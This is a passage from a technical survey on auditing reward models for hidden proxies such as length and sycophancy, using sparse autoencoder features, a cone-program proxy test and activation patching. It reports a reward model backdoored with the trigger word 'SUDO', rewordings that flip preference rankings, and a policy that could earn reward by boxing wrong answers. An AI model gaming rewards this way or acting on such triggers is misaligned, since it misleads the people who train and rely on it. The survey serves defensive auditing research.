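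2. They cut off the layers above, attach the SAE's encoder with its weights frozen, and put a linear head on the features. They then train the head and the remaining layers of the language model on the Skywork preference pairs, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.
3. They run the finished model on a different preference dataset and record the text that activates each feature. GPT-4o describes what the passages have in common and rates the pattern's consistency from 1 to 5.
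4. To change what the model rewards, they edit a feature's weight in the head.

The reward is Σ fᵢvᵢ, where the vᵢ are the learned weights of the new head, so no reward is lost to reconstruction error. GPT-4o linked one feature, with a weight of +0.00080, to calculations and programming, and another, with a weight of −0.00083, to derogatory language.

Zhang and colleagues tested editing by picking the feature most closely associated with safety and multiplying its weight by a constant. Scores for the preferred answers to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores barely changed. Such an edit can affect only answers in which the feature is active. The test shows that the edit was selective, but not whether it made the model more accurate.

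SARM's accuracy on RewardBench 2 is competitive with that of ordinary reward models:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SARM (4.3 billion parameters) | 73.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM | 66.5 |
| SARM, with an SAE trained on every token | 71.5 |
| SARM, with a randomly initialised layer in place of the encoder | 68.4 |

Most of SARM's lead over Skywork-Llama-8B comes from handling ties, one of the six categories. Without that category, the lead shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.7. SARM also scores lower on safety (91.3 against 94.2) and factuality (68.5 against 69.7). The scores for other models come from the public leaderboard, so differences in training could explain a gap this small. A fairer test would be to train a conventional head on the same middle layer with the same data. The comparison with a randomly initialised layer is not a substitute, because adding such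 a layer could be worse than adding nothing. Still, the results suggest that a reward model can be built from sparse features without losing much accuracy.

SARM is less useful for auditing an existing reward model, because it is a new model with its own weights and possibly its own proxies. Training also changes the layers beneath the frozen encoder, so a feature may start responding to different text. Naming the features after training helps keep the names accurate, but training can still turn a feature into a proxy.

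### Three other uses of sparse features

Three projects by other researchers have used sparse features to examine a finished reward model, sort its training data and build a small reward model with few resources. They are *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a forum post by Logan Riggs about a 7-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model); *SAFER* (2026), by Shi, Xie and colleagues; and *SparseRM* (2025), by Liu, Li and colleagues.

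| Project | Source of the activations | How the researchers chose features | How they linked features to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riggs | Six layers of a reward model | Largest estimated effect on the score | Removed the feature and scored the answer again |
| SAFER | One layer of a reward model | Difference in activity between chosen and rejected answers, then a rating by GPT-4o | Amplified one feature in a small test |
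| SparseRM | One layer of a frozen language model | Difference in how often they were active in chosen and rejected answers | Trained a small nonlinear network on 256 directions |

Riggs had about 32,000 features per layer, too many to remove one at a time. He used a gradient-based approximation, which takes little compute, to pick out 300, then removed each in turn to measure its actual effect. One feature was active when an answer contained "I don't know", and removing it raised one chosen answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Three others were active when the answer told users they were right or conceded a mistake. Adding such a concession to a correct answer to a factual question raised its score considerably, and removing the three features reversed part of the increase. This looks like the sycophancy that whole-model tests have found, but here it is traced to particular features.

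The model also penalized web addresses, and scored answers with a made-up address below an unrelated fact about Paris. A commenter on the post found a likely source in the training data. In pairs where only one answer contained "https://", that answer was rejected 940 times and preferred 199 times. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a model that could detect only the presence of an address would subtract about 1.6 points for it. The underlying language model, GPT-J, was weak by 2024 standards, so these particular features may not appear in newer reward models.

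Shi and colleagues trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on their activations. They scored each feature by

sᵢ = (Aᵢ⁺ − Aᵢ⁻) / (Aᵢ⁺ + Aᵢ⁻ + C),

where Aᵢ⁺ and Aᵢ⁻ are its total activity in chosen and rejected answers. The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the relevance to safety of the features with the largest scores, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating.

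They used these features to find the preference pairs that taught the model the most about safety. Reversing the labels on 0.5% of pairs chosen this way, then retraining, cut the 1-billion-parameter model's safety score from 92.3 to 83.1, while its score on ordinary chat hardly changed, from 89.4 to 89.1. Reversing the same number of random pairs lowered neither score. The 32 features together clearly carry information about safety, but they could carry it even if the reward head gave them no weight. The direct evidence that a feature influences the reward comes from a test on 40 preference pairs, where multiplying one feature by five raised the scores of chosen answers by 1.04 points on safety prompts and 0.02 on chat prompts.

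Liu and colleagues wanted to build an efficient reward model rather than audit one. They multiplied the activations by the directions of the selected features and fed the 256 results into a small network. This method trains less than 1% as many parameters as conventional reward models do, but its score isn't a weighted sum of the features, so no feature has a fixed weight.

The inputs also differ from feature values. In the small example above, answer A has a length feature of 0.5, but the dot product of its activations (0.7, 1.1, −0.4) with the length direction is 0.98. Nearly half of this comes from the working feature, because the working and length directions overlap. An auditor who treated the result as a measure of length would count correct working as length.

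SparseRM's accuracy is weak evidence that its features are the right decomposition. On a safety dataset, it picked the better answer 94.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for random directions and 94.7% for all the original activations. But filtering a language model's training data with SparseRM worked slightly better than filtering it with the dense version (79.9% against 78.7% on the safety test), which Liu and colleagues attribute to features that generalize better to new text.

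### Detecting fragile preferences

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used SAEs to detect inputs that make a reward model reverse its ranking of two answers. The researchers started with answer pairs that four reward models ranked correctly, then altered them in three ways intended to preserve their meaning. GPT-4o reworded the most influential parts of both answers until the ranking flipped. The researchers also tried adding a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one. For one model deliberately corrupted in training, they inserted its trigger word, "SUDO", into the prompt.

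On pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, rewording flipped 31–53% of the correct rankings, depending on the model, and added phrases flipped 27–76%. The trigger word flipped 92.5% of the corrupted model's rankings. Some reworded answers had a noticeably different tone, so a human judge might also have reconsidered a few of those rankings.

The researchers then trained a small classifier to distinguish the altered pairs from the originals. It detected rewording with 51–56% accuracy, close to guessing, when given the difference between the two answers' raw activations, and with 92–95% accuracy when given SAE features. For the corrupted model's trigger, accuracy was 54.3% with raw activations and 92.7% with SAE features.

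These results show that SAE features can reveal a change that is hard to see in averaged activations. However, the classifier may have learned GPT-4o's style of rewording rather than the cause of the flip. When Claude did the rewording, accuracy with SAE features fell to 72.5%. Adding pairs that GPT-4o reworded without flipping the ranking would help distinguish these explanations. The SAE may also have had an advantage because its features were computed for each token before averaging, so a feature active on one informative word could remain detectable, while the raw activations were averaged directly.

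### Reward lost in reconstruction

The sum over features leaves out w·e, the reconstruction error's contribution to the reward. In the small example, the features contribute 2.7 to A's reward and 3.1 to B's. Suppose the actual activations are (0.7, 1.1, −0.4) for A and (0.2, 1.3, −1.1) for B. The reward head then scores A at 2.9 and B at 2.8, which reverses the ranking even though the error accounts for less than 1% of each activation vector's squared length.

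This can happen because SAE training treats errors in every direction alike, while only errors along w change the reward. Even when reconstruction error is low, an auditor should therefore run the reward head on both the original and the reconstructed activations, and report how closely the scores match and how often the rankings agree.

Riggs found that SAEs for later layers reconstructed the activations poorly and had features that were harder to interpret. The reward head takes the last layer's activations as input, so an auditor may have to choose between fixed reward weights at the last layer and features that are easier to interpret in the middle layers.

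*Preference Instability in Reward Models* gives a sense of how much reconstruction can hurt a reward model's performance. One of its methods for suppressing features replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them. With features chosen for the reworded pairs, this lowered one Skywork model's RewardBench 2 score from 87.0 to 81.4 and another's from 83.0 to 59.6. These drops combine the effects of reconstruction and suppression, so they don't measure either one alone. The study found almost no loss when it kept the model's original reward and added a correction based on the features.

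A simple fix is to calculate the reconstruction error first and add it back after changing a feature. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, do this when they set features to zero in a language model. The intervention then changes only the chosen features, but any proxy in the error will remain, and no test of the features will find it.

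### One concept spread over many features

An SAE may represent one concept with many features, which researchers call feature splitting. In the preference model that Riggs studied, separate features responded to "https", the slashes, the full stop and endings such as "com". Removing the five most important of these still did not close the reward gap between answers with and without a web address. The model's response to thanks was also split over four features: one for "Thank you", two for parts of "No problem" and one for the punctuation after the thanks.

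The test is more likely to miss a proxy that is split across several narrow features, because each feature can have little influence as well as a weak association. Suppose ten features are each active in a different tenth of flattering answers and add 0.1 points where they are active. Removing one lowers the average score of flattering answers by only 0.01 points, while removing all ten lowers it by 0.1. The auditor should test the group's total contribution, Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ), as one component, but this requires knowing which features belong together.

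An obvious way to find related features is to look for similar directions. This would have worked for the web-address features, whose directions were similar, but it would have been less reliable for repeated text. Riggs needed two features to explain most of that effect, one for the repetition and one for the punctuation after it. The cosine similarity of their directions was only 0.14, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. That is about nine times the typical value for random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions, but four other features were more similar to the first. Riggs found the second feature through its effect on the reward.

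### Names that mislead

The passages that activate a feature may fit several descriptions. In SARM, GPT-4o described feature 60427 as being about communication, privacy and ethics, but one passage that activates it is a stock closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. The feature has a positive weight, so SARM may be rewarding polite closing lines through a feature labeled as ethics. A sentence about reusable code appears among the examples for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". A few examples can't settle what these features measure, but they show why an auditor should read the passages as well as the name.

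A feature's name can also be right about the topic but wrong about the attitude towards it. SAFER's highest-ranked feature was more active in chosen answers, which are usually the safer ones, yet GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful material. Shi and colleagues list feature 11702 among those linked to unsafe behaviour, but GPT-4o's description of it emphasises avoiding harm and promoting respect. Refusals often mention the harmful request, so one feature might respond to the topic in both refusals and harmful answers.

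Shi and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings against people's. The safety scores matched for more than 80% of 500 random features and never differed by more than two points on the five-point scale. This shows GPT-4o can tell whether a feature concerns safety, but a feature for refusals and a feature for dangerous instructions would both get the top score.

A feature's label sometimes has no apparent connection to the behaviour the feature tracks. Bohacek and colleagues found a feature that became more active as answers became more sycophantic, but its published label was "List structure markers in German and Russian descriptions of qualities". An auditor who searched the labels for "flattery" or "agreement" would have missed it.

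### Features that track a confound

A feature with a sensible name and a clear effect may still track something that accompanies the named quality rather than the quality itself. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems. They trained an SAE on a language model's activations for these attempts, then looked for features that distinguished the two groups.

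The silhouette score measures how well the groups separate. It runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when groups overlap. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features, and it rose to 0.79 after only the features that distinguished the groups were kept and plotted in two dimensions. Choosing features because they separate the groups guarantees some separation, so the higher score alone doesn't show that these features are signs of good reasoning.

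Much of the difference was whether the attempt was complete. A final answer appeared in a box in 99% of high-reward attempts and 69% of low-reward ones, and the reasoning section was closed properly in 100% and 83%, respectively. A classifier that used only these two cues and length had an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although the estimate was imprecise (±0.20). A classifier based on the attempts' words reached 0.75–0.83. An SAE trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups at all, and Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their own SAE had mostly fitted the particular examples.

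These features came from a language model, but SAFER and SparseRM face the same risk because they also select features by comparing better and worse answers. This method can select a feature for any attribute that differs between the two groups. The confound isn't necessarily a fault in the reward, since a complete solution usually deserves more points than an unfinished one. But if the feature responds to the box itself, a language model could earn the reward by boxing a wrong answer.

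Bohacek and colleagues tried to avoid confounds in their search for sycophancy features by comparing answers with different degrees of sycophancy. A language model rewrote each neutral answer three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so. They kept features whose average activity rose or stayed level at each step from the neutral answer to one of the extremes. Then they compared the features' total activity with seven attributes: flattery, submissive language, politeness, over-eagerness, positive sentiment, conforming to the user's beliefs and failing to correct false assumptions. For five of the seven, the correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.75, compared with 0.08 to 0.21 for random features. In three new sets of scenarios, all five except politeness remained significant.

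Bohacek and colleagues take this as evidence that the features track sycophancy rather than surface traits. The politeness result supports this, but positive sentiment, which they listed as an attribute of sycophancy, is also a surface trait. The selected features did better than random ones, which shows that they are related to the listed attributes but doesn't show which attribute drives them.

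The graded answers also have a weakness. A judge that scored sycophancy from −10 to 10 gave the three increasingly sycophantic versions averages of 9.70, 9.88 and 9.50. A feature whose activation kept rising across them could be tracking degrees of sycophancy too fine for the judge's scale, or more effusive wording. An auditor could test this by comparing answers that bluntly agree with a false belief to answers that warmly correct it. A sycophancy feature should be more active on the first kind, and a warmth feature on the second.

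## Testing the parts: association, influence and a worked example

Every decomposition produces a list of contributions that add up to the reward. The auditor then has to find out whether any of them, alone or in combination, acts as a proxy. Checking every combination is not feasible, since even 30 features have more than a billion subsets. Yeom and colleagues avoid this for linear models by turning the search into a geometry problem, which a computer solved in under a second for their models.

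### The test for a linear model

A linear model has the form Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ. For a linear reward head on sparse features, Xᵢ is the value of feature i and βᵢ is its reward weight. The auditor should add the reconstruction error's contribution, w·e, as another term. Named objectives also fit this form. ArmoRM's gate changes the weights from prompt to prompt, but the auditor can treat each weighted score as an input with a coefficient of 1.

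Yeom and colleagues define three quantities:

- **Component:** any sum P = Σ αᵢβᵢXᵢ in which each αᵢ is between 0 and 1.
- **Association:** the squared correlation between P and the attribute Z, or Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P)·Var(Z)).
- **Influence:** Var(P) / Var(Ŷ), the component's variance relative to that of the whole output.

A component can include all, part or none of each contribution, but it cannot enlarge a contribution or reverse its sign. Fractions are allowed because β₁X₁ + 0.5β₃X₃ may track the attribute better than either β₁X₁ or β₁X₁ + β₃X₃.

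The influence formula comes from the swapping test of Datta and colleagues. If P takes its value from another randomly chosen example while everything else stays the same, the average squared change in the output is 2·Var(P). Yeom and colleagues also prove that variance is the only measure, up to a constant factor, that is never negative, is zero only for constants, and adds up for components with zero covariance. No such measure could add up for all components, because P and −P sum to zero and would both need zero influence. Influence can also exceed 1 when other parts of the model cancel a component.

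Association here means only linear association. A reward for answers close to some ideal length could have no correlation with length, so the auditor should also test transformed versions of the attribute, such as squared length.

### Three contributions to a reward

Suppose a reward is the sum of three contributions: A for elaboration, B for lists and C for correctness. Let Z be answer length, scaled to have a variance of 1. A and B each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with Z, but are uncorrelated with each other. C has a variance of 2 and is unrelated to A, B and Z.

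The whole reward has a variance of 4. A alone has an association of 0.6² = 0.36 and an influence of 1/4 = 0.25, and so does B. For A + B, the covariance with length is 1.2 and the variance is 2, so the association is 1.2²/2 = 0.72 and the influence is 2/4 = 0.5. Combining them doubles the association because the squared covariance quadruples while the variance doubles. An auditor who required an association of at least 0.5 and tested contributions one at a time would flag neither A nor B.

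The effect can be much larger for sparse features. In the earlier example, ten features each respond to a different tenth of flattering answers. If half of all answers are flattering, each feature has an association of only 0.05 with flattery, but their sum has an association of 1. A search over components can find this group without anyone knowing in advance which features belong together.

### The search as a cone program

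Yeom and colleagues represent each variable as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation between the variables. All the arrows whose association with Z is at least ε then lie inside a cone around Z, or inside the opposite cone if the correlation is negative. With ε = 0.5, for example, they lie within 45 degrees of its axis. The search looks for the longest arrow inside a cone that the auditor can build from the model's contributions:

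maximise Var(P), subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 and sd(P) ≤ s·Cov(P, Z) / (√ε·sd(Z)).

Here sd is the standard deviation, and s is 1 for positive correlations and −1 for negative ones. The auditor runs the search once for each value of s. The model has (ε, δ)-proxy use exactly when one of the two best solutions has an influence of at least δ.

In the example, the best solution at ε = 0.5 is A + B + 0.66C, with an influence of 0.72. Correctness is unrelated to length, but the search adds as much correctness as the threshold allows because this increases the component's influence. The auditor should therefore repeat the search at higher values of ε. At ε = 0.72, only A + B is left.

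This version of the search is exact but can be hard to solve, because maximising a variance is not a convex problem and an algorithm may get stuck at a local maximum. The fast version instead maximises Σ αᵢ·sd(βᵢXᵢ), which makes it a second-order cone program, a standard extension of linear programming. *Second-Order Cone Programming for P-Spline Simulation Metamodeling* (2015) notes that known algorithms solve such programs approximately in polynomial time.

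The standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations, so the fast version can overestimate influence but never underestimate it. If even the overestimate is below δ, the model has no proxy at those thresholds. If it is above δ, the model may or may not have one. In the example, the fast version returns the same component as the exact version but estimates its influence at 2.16, three times the true value. The auditor can calculate the real association and influence of the returned component, but if that component misses either threshold, a different one might still meet both.

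The largest model Yeom and colleagues tested had 90 inputs. With 65,536 sparse features, an auditor would probably have to drop those that barely affect the reward before searching, and the guarantee would then cover only the remaining features.

### Exempting an input

Yeom and colleagues also let the auditor declare one input exempt, meaning that the model may rely on it even though it correlates with the attribute. A proxy that includes this input is exempt if it meets two conditions:

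- Without the exempt input, the component is no longer a proxy.
- The component's association with Z exceeds that of the exempt input alone by less than a chosen tolerance, ε′.

The tolerance guards against an exempt input combining with a harmless one to form a proxy. Suppose the exempt input X₁ equals length minus an unrelated quantity X₂. X₂ is not a proxy by itself, but X₁ + X₂ is exactly length.

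Suppose the auditor exempts elaboration in the example and sets ε to 0.5 and ε′ to 0.1. Removing A from the component A + B leaves B, whose association of 0.36 is too low for a proxy. But A + B has an association of 0.72, above the 0.46 that the tolerance allows, so it isn't exempt. To find such cases, the auditor runs the search once with α₁ fixed at zero and once with the association threshold raised to X₁'s association plus ε′.

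The rule covers only one exempt input, and Yeom and colleagues leave the case of several to future work. This limits its use with sparse autoencoders, which may spread one legitimate concept over many features. The auditor can fix α at zero for the whole group of features, but must also decide how to measure the group's association. The exemption also applies to every answer, so if elaboration is exempt, the reward model may reward padding as well as detail the user needs.

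### Results from two policing models

The Chicago police used a model called the Strategic Subject List to estimate people's risk of being involved in a shooting. Yeom and colleagues did not have the model, so they fitted a linear substitute to its scores for 290,085 people, using the same eight inputs. The substitute explained about 80% of the variation in the scores.

They found only weak proxies for race. Among components with an association of at least 0.01, the highest influence was 0.88. This maximum fell to 0.11 when the association threshold was 0.03, and to below 0.01 when it was 0.05. At the 0.05 threshold, the exact search stopped early because of a numerical problem, and the fast version found a slightly more influential component (0.0080 against 0.0065). The fast version's estimates of influence were generally three to four times too high. Exempting gang membership, the input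 most associated with race, left no component with an association of 0.033 or more.

Their other model predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 90 census and policing variables, none of which measured race directly. The attribute was the difference between the percentages of black and white residents. Its association was 0.48 with the actual crime rate and 0.65 with the model's predictions. The single input most associated with the attribute reached 0.73, but a component that combined 58 of the 90 inputs reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34. A list of the inputs most correlated with race would therefore have understated how well the model could track race.

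Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, so it varied far more than the predictions did. Other inputs cancelled most of its variation. Exempting any one input made little difference, because the remaining inputs could form a proxy nearly as strong.

### Adding a length penalty

Cancellation is likely in reward models because developers often add a correction for length. Suppose they add a penalty D = −1.2Z to the example. The covariance between the reward and length is then 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0, so a developer who checks the correlation will conclude that the length bias is gone. The variance of the reward falls to 4 + 1.44 − 2.88 = 2.56, and the component test gives these results:

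| Component | Association with length | Influence before penalty | Influence after penalty | Share of the reward–length correlation after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (elaboration) | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.39 | +0.375 |
| B (lists) | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.39 | +0.375 |
| A + B | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.78 | +0.75 |
| C (correctness) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0 |
| D (penalty) | 1 | – | 0.56 | −0.75 |

A + B has the same association as before and even more influence, because its variance is now a larger fraction of the total. D is a perfect proxy for length, since neither measure depends on the direction of an effect.

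The last column therefore adds to the test by showing which components' associations with length cancel out. It divides each component's covariance with length by the standard deviations of length and the whole reward, so the values for A, B, C and D add up to the correlation between the whole reward and length.

### Was the cancelled proxy a fault?

The argument against calling it a fault is that the reward no longer favours long answers in these data. *Reward Bias Substitution* calculates that, when the attributes are normally distributed and the reward is linear, idealised training shifts the average of each attribute by its covariance with the reward, divided by the strength of the KL penalty. At a KL penalty strength of 1, average length would rise by 1.2 without the length penalty D and would not change with it.

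Elaboration and lists would still increase, but by 0.28 each instead of 1. Two answers of the same length get the same length penalty, so the one with more lists still earns all the points B gives for lists. If lists do not deserve those points, the penalty has not fixed the problem, and an auditor would have to test for lists separately to find it.

The balance also depends on the correlations staying the same. They would in the idealised case, but a real language model might learn to write lists of very short items and to put more detail into fewer words. Suppose this lowers the correlations of A and B with length from 0.6 to 0.2. The covariance between reward and length becomes 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8 and the reward's variance becomes 4.48, so the correlation is −0.8/√4.48, or about −0.38. The same reward model now tends to give shorter answers higher rewards.

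*Reward Bias Substitution* tested a curve-fitting length correction and found that the direction of the bias also varied afterwards. Among answers to the same prompt, length and reward were negatively correlated for the four newer reward models on general instructions, but positively correlated for all five models on maths problems.

Some cancellation is less fragile. If D were exactly −(A + B), the terms would cancel on every possible answer and the reward would be C alone. The finding would then result only from how the auditor had written the model down. The auditor can tell the cases apart by calculating the variance of A + B + D, which is zero for exact cancellation and 0.56 in the example. Repeating the test on other kinds of prompt will also show whether the cancellation holds.

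The cancelled proxy in the example is best treated as a hidden fault. It could distort the reward once the answers change, even though it does not make them longer now. Deleting only A + B would make the problem worse, because the remaining reward, C + D, has a correlation of −0.65 with length.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Reward scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt, so the auditor should apply the test to differences within prompts. Suppose an easy question has answers of 100 and 200 words that score 5 and 4, and a hard one has answers of 600 and 700 words that score 9 and 8. Across all four answers, length and score correlate at 0.90. But in the within-prompt comparison, which is the one that matters for training, the longer answer scores one point lower each time.

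For every pair of answers, the auditor subtracts one answer's contributions and attribute value from the other's and analyses the differences. The order of subtraction should be random so that the differences average close to zero. When a prompt has several answers, subtracting the prompt's average from each serves the same purpose. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends this kind of centring and suggests comparing the result with the one from pooled data. A feature that matters only in the pooled data reflects differences between prompts, which do not affect the trained policy.

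### Holding correctness fixed

A component may track length only because correct answers tend to be longer. The simplest safeguard is to use only pairs in which both answers are correct or both are wrong, as in the length test in *One Bias After Another*. This requires correctness labels and discards the remaining pairs.

Alternatively, the auditor can use regression to remove whatever correctness predicts from both the component and length, then correlate what is left. This adjustment is only as good as the correctness labels. Suppose the component and length each have a correlation of 0.6 with correctness and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other is 0.36 before the adjustment and should be zero after it. But if random errors reduce the labels' correlation with true correctness to 0.8, the adjusted correlation is 0.17, and the component wrongly appears to be a length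 proxy.

The usual standard errors for such regressions can also be wrong. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, point out that a pricing algorithm always returns the same price for the same customer. The regression's errors therefore come from parts of the algorithm that it is too simple to fit, rather than from random noise. In quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers, the usual standard errors were off by a factor of up to 2.6, in either direction. Reward models normally give the same answer the same score, so auditors should use the robust standard errors that Huang and Hooker recommend.

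The problem is worse when an auditor compares two regressions, such as one with correctness and one without, to see how much the effect of length changes. Both regressions use the same scores, so their errors are related. Huang and Hooker detected proxy discrimination at none of the 34 insurers when they used a formula that treats the errors as independent. With the corrected formula, they found a statistically significant effect at all 34, and it was large enough to matter at 16.

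### Choosing thresholds

Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05. Both measures are squared, so a sizeable effect can look small. An association of 0.05 is a correlation of about 0.22. If the difference in reward between two answers has a standard deviation of 2 points, a component with an influence of 0.05 has a standard deviation of 0.45 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 0.45-point lead raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 61%.

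Even low thresholds can miss large but rare effects, so the auditor should look at the largest contributions as well.

A component can fall below the threshold without passing. Huang and Hooker use three verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. To pass, a firm must show that the effect is within the permitted range, not just that the test failed to detect one. Suppose a component chosen in advance has a correlation of 0.10 with length, and the limit is 0.22. With 100 independent pairs, an approximate 90% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.26, so the auditor can't rule out a proxy. With 1,000 pairs, the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.15 and the component passes.

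### False findings from large searches

Given enough features, some combination will always fit the attribute by chance. Suppose 500 features are noise and the auditor has 1,000 pairs. A regression of length on all 500 would explain about half of the variation in length. The search can't reverse the sign of a contribution, which roughly halves this figure, so it would find a component with an association of about 0.25. Even with 100 noise features, the association would be about 0.05, the threshold that Yeom and colleagues suggest. With thousands of features and 1,000 pairs, a perfect fit is almost certain.

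Chance associations are not a serious concern in the crime model, because 90 noise inputs and 1,994 communities would give an association of only about 0.02. They could be a greater concern with sparse autoencoders, which have far more features.

The main protection is to search on one set of pairs, fix the α values, and then measure association and influence on new pairs from different prompts. A component built from noise will have an association of about 0.001 on 1,000 new pairs. If the auditor searches for the highest possible association, the figure from the search data will on average overestimate the true maximum and the figure from new pairs will underestimate it, so reporting both gives a rough range.

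Shuffled labels provide another check. The auditor randomly reassigns the length differences among the pairs, reruns the whole search, including any step that selected features, and repeats this B times. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formula for the p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffled results at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. An auditor who tests 20 attributes might divide the usual 5% threshold by 20 to get 0.0025. Reaching that threshold requires at least 399 shuffles.

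The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain responses because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The 2025 paper reports similar results for neural networks. Simple classifiers were trained to detect positive or negative sentiment from the activations of BERT, a language model. Classifiers for every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on copies of BERT with random weights.

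For a proxy audit, a comparison with random weights is less important than one with shuffled labels. The random-weight comparison shows whether training created the information, but an auditor needs to know whether the reward uses it. A feature that tracks length even in an untrained network can still be a proxy once the reward head gives it weight.

Auditors could identify which individual features are related to an attribute by adapting a method that *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied to sentiment. The method creates an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but no direct link to the label. It then fits one regression to all the features and copies, and keeps the features whose weights exceed those of their copies by a large enough margin. The number of copies whose weights exceed those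 of their originals by the same margin is an estimate of how many of the chosen features are false findings.

Enkhbayar kept 129 of 512 features, aiming for no more than 10% false findings on average. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, but the test shows only that the evidence was too weak to keep them. The method needs more examples than features, so Enkhbayar first reduced 32,768 features to the 512 most active, which could exclude a rare but important proxy. Enkhbayar also generated the copies by assuming that feature values follow a normal distribution, which poorly describes features that are usually zero.

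Even a reliable finding may not identify a unique set of features. Tschantz notes that if two inputs are nearly identical, ridge regression gives each a weight of 0.5, while lasso regression, the kind Enkhbayar used, may give either one a weight of zero. A small change in the data can then switch which input looks like the proxy. An auditor should repeat the search on different samples of prompts and group the features that keep replacing one another.

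## Confirming that a suspected part causes the reward

A component that passes the test for length may be responding to something else that varies with length. Even if it does respond to length, changing it may not change the reward by the amount its share of the score suggests. To check for both problems, an auditor can edit the answer's text to see whether length itself affects the reward, and edit the activations to see whether the component carries that effect.

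### Why a part's share can differ from its effect

The linear sum of shares describes only the last step. Before that, later layers use the outputs of earlier layers to compute their own. Suppose an early layer adds 1.0 point to the score of long answers, and this causes a later layer to subtract 0.7. Their shares are +1.0 and −0.7, but removing the early layer would lower the score by only 0.3, because the later layer would no longer subtract anything. A share can also understate a layer's effect. A layer that detects length may have a share of zero, yet later layers may use its output to compute a large reward for length.

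The share corresponds to a direct effect, the change in the output when one part changes and every other part keeps its original value. The total effect also includes how later parts respond. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. Each layer of a transformer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which processes each token separately. Early sublayers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the last sublayers had only direct effects. When the researchers replaced the output of a middle attention sublayer, later parts compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

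*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by subtraction. If an attention head (one of several units in an attention sublayer) has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the output by only 0.2, the paper counts the other 0.3 as self-repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such compensation is not a reaction to damage. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and varied the strength λ of an early signal that separates the two. At λ = 1 the signal is untouched, at 0 it is gone, and at −1 it has the value it would have for the opposite statement. Over this range, a later part's contribution to the verdict was close to a straight line:

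E(λ) = own + γλ

Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope γ clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A part with own = 0.1 and γ = −0.4 normally contributes 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, but contributes +0.1 once the signal is removed. The part seems to compensate for the removal, although its rule has not changed. If removing a length component barely changes a reward model's score, the auditor should look for a later part that normally counteracts that component.

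### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching measures a part's total effect by giving it the value it has on a different input. With a preference pair, the auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Run the reward model on the preferred answer and record the score.
2. Run it on the rejected answer and save the output of the suspected part.
3. Run it on the preferred answer again, but substitute the saved output for the part's own. Let all later layers compute as usual.
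4. Subtract the new score from the first one.

Suppose the preferred answer scores 5.0 and the rejected one 1.0. If the preferred answer scores 3.0 after the patch, the part's effect is 2.0 points, or half the original gap between the two answers' scores.

This version is called noising. Denoising goes the other way, copying the part's output from the preferred answer into the run on the rejected one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that noising tests whether a part is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose a reward model has two length detectors and either one alone is enough to produce the full reward. Noising one of them leaves the reward unchanged, while denoising one restores it in full, so an auditor who used only noising would wrongly rule out both.

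*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the metric and the method of corrupting the input can change which parts appear important. An auditor should choose both before patching, as with the thresholds for association and influence.

### Comparing shares with patching in two reward models

Nadaf compared the two measures in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, calculating each part's share from about 695 RewardBench pairs per model (200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity). In both models, the last MLP sublayer was among the ten largest contributors on at least 192 of the 200 pairs in each of the first three categories.

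Patching all 64 sublayers took about 30 minutes per pair, and Nadaf did it for only one pair in each of three categories. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a sublayer's share and the size of its patching effect. A value of 1 would mean the two measures rank the sublayers in the same order.

| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
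| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

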